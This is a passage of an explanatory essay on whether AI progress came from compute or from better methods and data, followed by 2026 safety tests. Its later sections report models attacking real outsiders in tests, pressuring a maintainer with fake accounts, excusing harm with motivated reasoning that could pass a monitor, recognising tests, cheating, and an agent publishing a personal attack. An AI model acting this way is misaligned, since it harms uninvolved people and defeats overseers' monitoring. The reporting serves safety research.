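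The group then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in powers of ten.

This is a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and as Epoch AI notes, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the target. If the measured difference between the two exponents is off by 25%, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Researchers have also put far less work into training large LSTMs well than large transformers, so the real gap may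 be smaller.

An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and reached a total above 20,000, which seemed to explain all of Ho and colleagues' figure. But on the trend the group used, compute budgets didn't come close to that level until 2024 or 2025. The revised total for 2023 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, untested methods or errors in either estimate.

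### Ideas that need large computers

An idea that helps little at first can therefore help a great deal once compute has grown. The Chinchilla correction made almost no difference at about 10²⁰ FLOP, so researchers working with small models had little reason to look for it.

Reasoning training probably also becomes more valuable with scale, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), because a model too weak to produce any correct answers has nothing to learn from. The same may be true of mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains at large scale, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Some ideas become less valuable with scale. Filtering the training text helps small models, but one study found that with enough compute it is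 best not to filter at all.

Faster computers made decades-old methods such as back-propagation far more valuable, which helps explain why they suddenly worked in the 2010s. The age of these methods is therefore weak evidence that ideas contributed little.

Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, only with more compute. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Part of the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI reported may therefore reflect growth in compute rather than better methods.

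One contest comes close to showing how fast methods improve when scale is fixed. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible, using the same eight chips and the same data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the results to estimate progress of about 30-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, or 1.6-fold a year. Some of the tricks probably work only on models of that size.

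Whether methods improve threefold or 1.6-fold a year matters for predictions that progress will stall. The audit of Cotra's model found that effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year, or about tenfold in a year. If hardware stopped growing, the same tenfold gain would take about two years with methods improving threefold a year, and nearly five years at 1.6-fold. A halt in the growth of compute could therefore slow AI much more than the usual threefold estimate implies, though the 1.6 figure leaves out gains from better data and reasoning training.

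Forethought points out that scale dependence could also mean faster progress later. If larger compute budgets make new kinds of ideas worthwhile, the methods available at 10³² FLOP could be much better than past progress would suggest.

### Rival estimates

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and raised the best guess to a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The new guess includes post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text), which the 2024 study left out. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because models reach the top scores.

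Ho also found the tenfold figure hard to reconcile with what had changed in the models. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, its methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho concluded that much of the gain must come from better data and from changes that help at large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, did not settle the question, because its estimates ranged very widely and it had too little data to check whether gains depend on scale.

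Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated a much higher figure. For each of a series of scores on an index of model ability, Scher found the least training compute that any model had used so far to reach it, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

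Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter objected that a reliable method would not produce such a spread. The commenter also blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute relative to their ability. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. For the following year, Scher expected about 20-fold, which was lower than the headline estimate, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

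Scher's method measures how quickly others match an ability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. The small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one, so part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from the large model's compute.

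Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to come from a different kind of system, thinks even Epoch AI's threefold figure is misleading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about fourfold a year. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the two figures are close only by coincidence. He thinks Epoch AI's figure mostly reflects the transformer becoming more valuable as compute grew, and Amodei's probably counts some gains twice.

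Suppose a company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the share of the chips' capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but the growth in compute already includes the full capacity of the new chips. Such gains are also limited, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

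Byrnes estimates that better learning methods, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a roughly tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Cotra assumed the same rate, but the rate in her model should have covered gains from every source.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from using the chips better and 8 from better data. This split is his guess, so it shows only that his account could be right.

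Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he wrote the post quickly. A more serious limitation is that he leaves out reasoning training because it doesn't fit neatly into a measure of efficiency. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much from this training, on some science and mathematics tests, as they would have from ten times the training compute. A figure that excludes those gains is therefore of little use for measuring progress since 2024.

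### The contribution of data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

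With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two improvements were mostly independent, so the new text also helped old recipes. Changing both gave a gain of about 1.6-fold a year.

The result depends on the tests and the size of the models. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection, did much worse than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because patents, program code and legal opinions helped little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic data (text written by other models) or material that companies pay experts to write, both of which could make data more important than they found.

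Gundlach thinks much of the improvement comes from how developers use data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text perhaps ten times or more, whereas people who later reproduced it used fresh text throughout. Gundlach suspects that higher-quality text, with the amount held fixed, accounted for only a two- to fourfold improvement.

Progress from training on more text supports the hardware-only view, which always included data as well. But much of the newer text is a better selection from the same web pages, which is closer to a new method than to more data.

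The table compares the main estimates. They differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning methods since 2018, without the transformer, the Chinchilla correction or data | About 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data for small models, 2019–2025 | About 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Methods at fixed model size and data, 2019–2026 | About 1.6-fold |
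| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods as compute grew, 2012–2023 | About 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods and data quality before post-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Methods and data for all training, as of early 2026 | About 10-fold |
| Scher | Catching up with existing abilities, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The lowest figures come from small models or leave out data, and the highest include post-training or distillation. The figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, but none alone gives the share of progress that came from ideas.

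### The compute needed to find new methods

Compute could also have driven progress indirectly, by enabling the experiments in which researchers discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the paper that introduced each one.

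Researchers often used little compute to discover these innovations. All the experiments in the transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a long training run. Researchers could have made half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

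This counts against the idea that progress in methods simply follows from bigger computers. But the compute used to develop innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of computation has been falling. Barnett also counts only published experiments, omitting failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed ideas on large models. Even the modest amount of compute used to develop the transformer was about 60 times what it took to train AlexNet, so few researchers could have afforded the same experiments ten years earlier.

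Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI by limiting compute, and concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow the discovery of new methods much. Forethought is more optimistic about limits on the size of training runs. One proposal would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its authors worry that better methods will soon allow dangerous systems below the cap. If most methods help only at large scale, the cap should work for longer than they fear. Barnett and Forethought could both be right, since researchers under a cap might keep finding new methods but benefit less from them.

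AI systems now do some of the search for new methods, so methods might keep improving faster and faster without more hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the figure at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. At that level, progress would not keep accelerating without more compute or researchers.

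### Which version of the claim survives

Researchers can also compare the contributions of hardware and ideas by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so ideas and hardware had contributed about equally to progress in that field.

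Figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough version of this test for language models. A typical training budget in 2023 was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a budget ten million times smaller, as in 2012, would be 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. On the smaller budget, the new methods would do as well as an LSTM trained with about 76 times as much compute, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Using the old methods on the 2023 budget would mean training an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 100,000 times that amount, so by this test compute mattered far more than new methods.

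The comparison overstates the contribution of compute, however, because counting FLOP leaves out the ideas that made it possible to use so much compute. An LSTM reads text one token after another, so it can't keep the thousands of parallel processors in a modern chip busy, and training one efficiently on a 2023 budget would have been extremely difficult. Patel and Han similarly argue that later changes to the transformer were valuable mainly because they made it possible for developers to use more compute.

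There is now stronger evidence for the weakest version of the hardware-only view, that the advances could not have happened when they did without faster computers. Even the transformer, the most valuable new method, would have brought only a small part of its gain with the computing power used in 2012.

Compute was probably the largest cause of progress in language models up to 2023, if larger datasets count as compute. This is less certain for the years since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho also observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Some of that improvement came from test-time compute, which these measurements don't include, so hardware may have contributed more than they show.

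The strongest claim, that compute and data were the only causes of progress, is false by every one of these measurements. Even in the contest where model size, chips and data stay the same, entrants keep finding faster ways to train. If the extrapolated curves are right, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 2023 levels of compute while using about 1/350 as much. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so switching to the transformer would have given roughly the same gain as four years of that growth.

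## Whether the danger stayed remote, and what the forecasts did to safety work

The date of AGI affects which safety research is worth starting. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years can train new researchers and work on theory, while someone who expects it in five has to work with the systems that already exist.

### How much the dates changed plans

The clearest evidence that a forecast influenced a major funder comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. Soon after Yudkowsky criticised her report, Biological Anchors, Karnofsky wrote that it had shaped his thinking about when transformative AI would arrive more than anything except his trust in other people's views. His median was around 2060, later than hers, partly because he thought claims of an early date carried a burden of proof. He also knew several people who had read the report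 and whose medians were 15 years away or less.

This shows that the report influenced his beliefs, but not that it changed any grant. It is unclear whether the report made readers more or less worried. Karnofsky compared it with what he took to be most people's intuition, that such AI was nowhere close and they could ignore it. A date in the 2050s would make the problem seem more urgent to someone with that intuition, and less urgent to someone who already agreed with Yudkowsky.

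In 2026 a critic of the report wrote that it had probably made the policies of effective altruists worse. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money for AI safety research. The critic asserts this harm without naming any grant that should have gone elsewhere or any project that started too late.

A forecast that put transformative AI too far in the future could have led funders to choose research that was too slow. Suppose that in 2021 a funder considered a research programme that would need ten years to produce anything useful. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 10%, so by her figures the programme had about a 90% chance of finishing in time. If the median forecast should have been 2030, that chance was less than half, and the funder might have done better with a quicker programme. To show that this happened,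 we would need to know which projects funders turned down and why.

It would be just as hard to show that Pinker's reassurance reduced funding for safety research. In 2023, five years after his book, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. By February 2026, a programme that AISI runs with partners had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend.

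There is better evidence that people changed their plans because of what AI systems could already do. Aaronson, for example, went to work on safety at OpenAI after GPT-3 changed his mind about deep learning. Forecasts can be useful even to people who don't know which one to believe. In 2024 AISI paid for interviews with AI researchers who disagreed about when AI would automate their work, and asked them how to test for the abilities involved. A reader of the 2026 criticism had once done something similar in business. When he was asked to forecast the market for carbon fibre in cars, reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so he published no number and drew a chart of possible developments and how to respond to each.

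### Breaking into a simulated company

The danger an AI system poses depends partly on what it can do and partly on what it tends to do. AISI published evidence on both in late 2026.

AISI measures hacking ability with simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had become the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not plant a weakness for the models to find, although they had done so in earlier tests.

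On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

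The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block requests for help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

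Safeguards offer only temporary protection, however, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its developer's filters, and in 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The test's lack of defenders is a more important limitation. A competent security team would have time to notice an intruder who takes 15 hours, and the test did not measure how well the models could avoid detection.

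AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Tests on real software and hardware show that the models' abilities are still limited. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

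### What a Claude model did in a test

In July 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on exercises that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

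In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the activity on 28 July after noticing unusual data leaving AISI's systems.

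During the attack, the model's written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

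After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Pinker had expected a clever machine to respect what its makers obviously meant. Mythos 5 could identify what its testers would object to and did it anyway, a possibility Aaronson had raised in arguing against Pinker.

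The finding is less certain for the six other models in the experiment. Five of them also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For three of those five, the contradiction was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always supported carrying on. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. They think the bias was probably towards finishing the task, and they suspect that training rewarded this too strongly, though they had little information about the training. Nothing in their account suggests that the model wanted power for its own sake, so this case doesn't count against Pinker's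 doubts that machines would crave domination.

To measure how common such behaviour is, they ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including the newer Mythos 5.1 at 0.3%, did so in 1% or less.

The low rates among newer Claude models may mean that Anthropic fixed much of the problem, but they may also mean that the models recognised the test. The newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better with real targets than it did in the test, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

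The rate also depends heavily on the scenario. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The two sets of simulations measured different behaviour, and neither measures how likely misconduct is in ordinary use.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the behaviour as severe. Anthropic's own analysis of similar incidents also found reasoning biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated. This kind of reasoning makes models harder to supervise. Anthropic uses automated monitors to review its models' actions, and in one of those incidents the model's false justification would probably have passed the monitor's review.

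Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by another company. That company's staff told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. After discovering the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

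Misconduct has also happened outside such tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, though the harm was small.

### The case that the danger is still small

AISI asked readers to treat the July incident with "caution and nuance", as The Record reports, and acknowledged that its own choices had helped make it possible. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising in a model with internet access and no filters. Other tests have been more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage AI safety research, and confirmed none.

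The response to the incident also supports Pinker's view that engineers learn from accidents. AISI found the problem within days, published it, tightened its security and worked with the developer to explain it. But Pinker had also seen no reason to think that engineers would give untested machines control of the physical world. AISI gave a model access to the open internet to test it, and did not expect it to target strangers.

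No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but that is little evidence for or against the more alarming forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk in September 2026 while putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. The two estimates are compatible because the second is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

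If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, it would be about 1% a year. The chance of getting through the first year unharmed would then be about 99%, compared with 100% if there were no risk, so a year without disaster barely helps to decide between the two views. No single date will settle the question either, as one did for Y2K. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against.

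The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for calm in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are most careful where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to notice problems and adapt. They want governments to strengthen defences against many kinds of harm instead of planning around superintelligence arriving suddenly.

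The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow, since Waymo needed years to go from a working car to a service in 14 cities. Their argument is weaker for hacking, because a criminal can use a new model without getting a regulator's approval or reorganising a company. They reply that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. That may be true of organisations with good security staff, but many others are slow to install repairs that already exist.

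People who call the danger remote may mean that it is far off or that it is unlikely. By late 2026, it was hard to argue that AI systems able to help with serious cyberattacks were far off. The tests of 2026 could not settle whether AI will ever threaten human survival, which remains a matter of judgement.

### Why the source of progress says little about safety

The share of AI progress that came from compute helps to explain why models became capable, but we can't use it to predict how they will behave. To extend Pinker's comparison with cars, we can't judge a car's brakes by knowing whether its speed comes from a bigger engine or a lighter body.

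AISI's tests illustrate this. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are both large language models, released by the same company within months of each other, but in the simulated exercises one attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and the other in 0.3%. Some of that gap may come from Mythos 5.1 recognising the test, but nobody could have predicted the gap from how much of each model's capability came from hardware and how much from new methods.

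A more capable model can be more dangerous even if its tendencies stay the same. Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models had not completed an attack. They found that Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or against the rules, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its score of zero is less reassuring if it mainly lacked the ability. A successor with the same tendencies and more skill could get past those obstacles, whether the skill came from a larger training run or a better method.

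A better-behaved model can also pose a greater risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model to date but said it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

AISI found that allowing AI agents more test-time compute changed how capable they appeared and how hard a task they could solve. A test that allows a model little compute can therefore underestimate what the model could do for a user who allows it more. Developers and governments who rely on such tests need to know how much compute an attacker could use, as well as how the model was trained.

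New methods can also affect safety, depending on what they reward. Reasoning training, for example, can reinforce cheating if the reward ignores how the model reached its answer. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. More compute would not correct such a reward, and might make the model better at getting around the rules.
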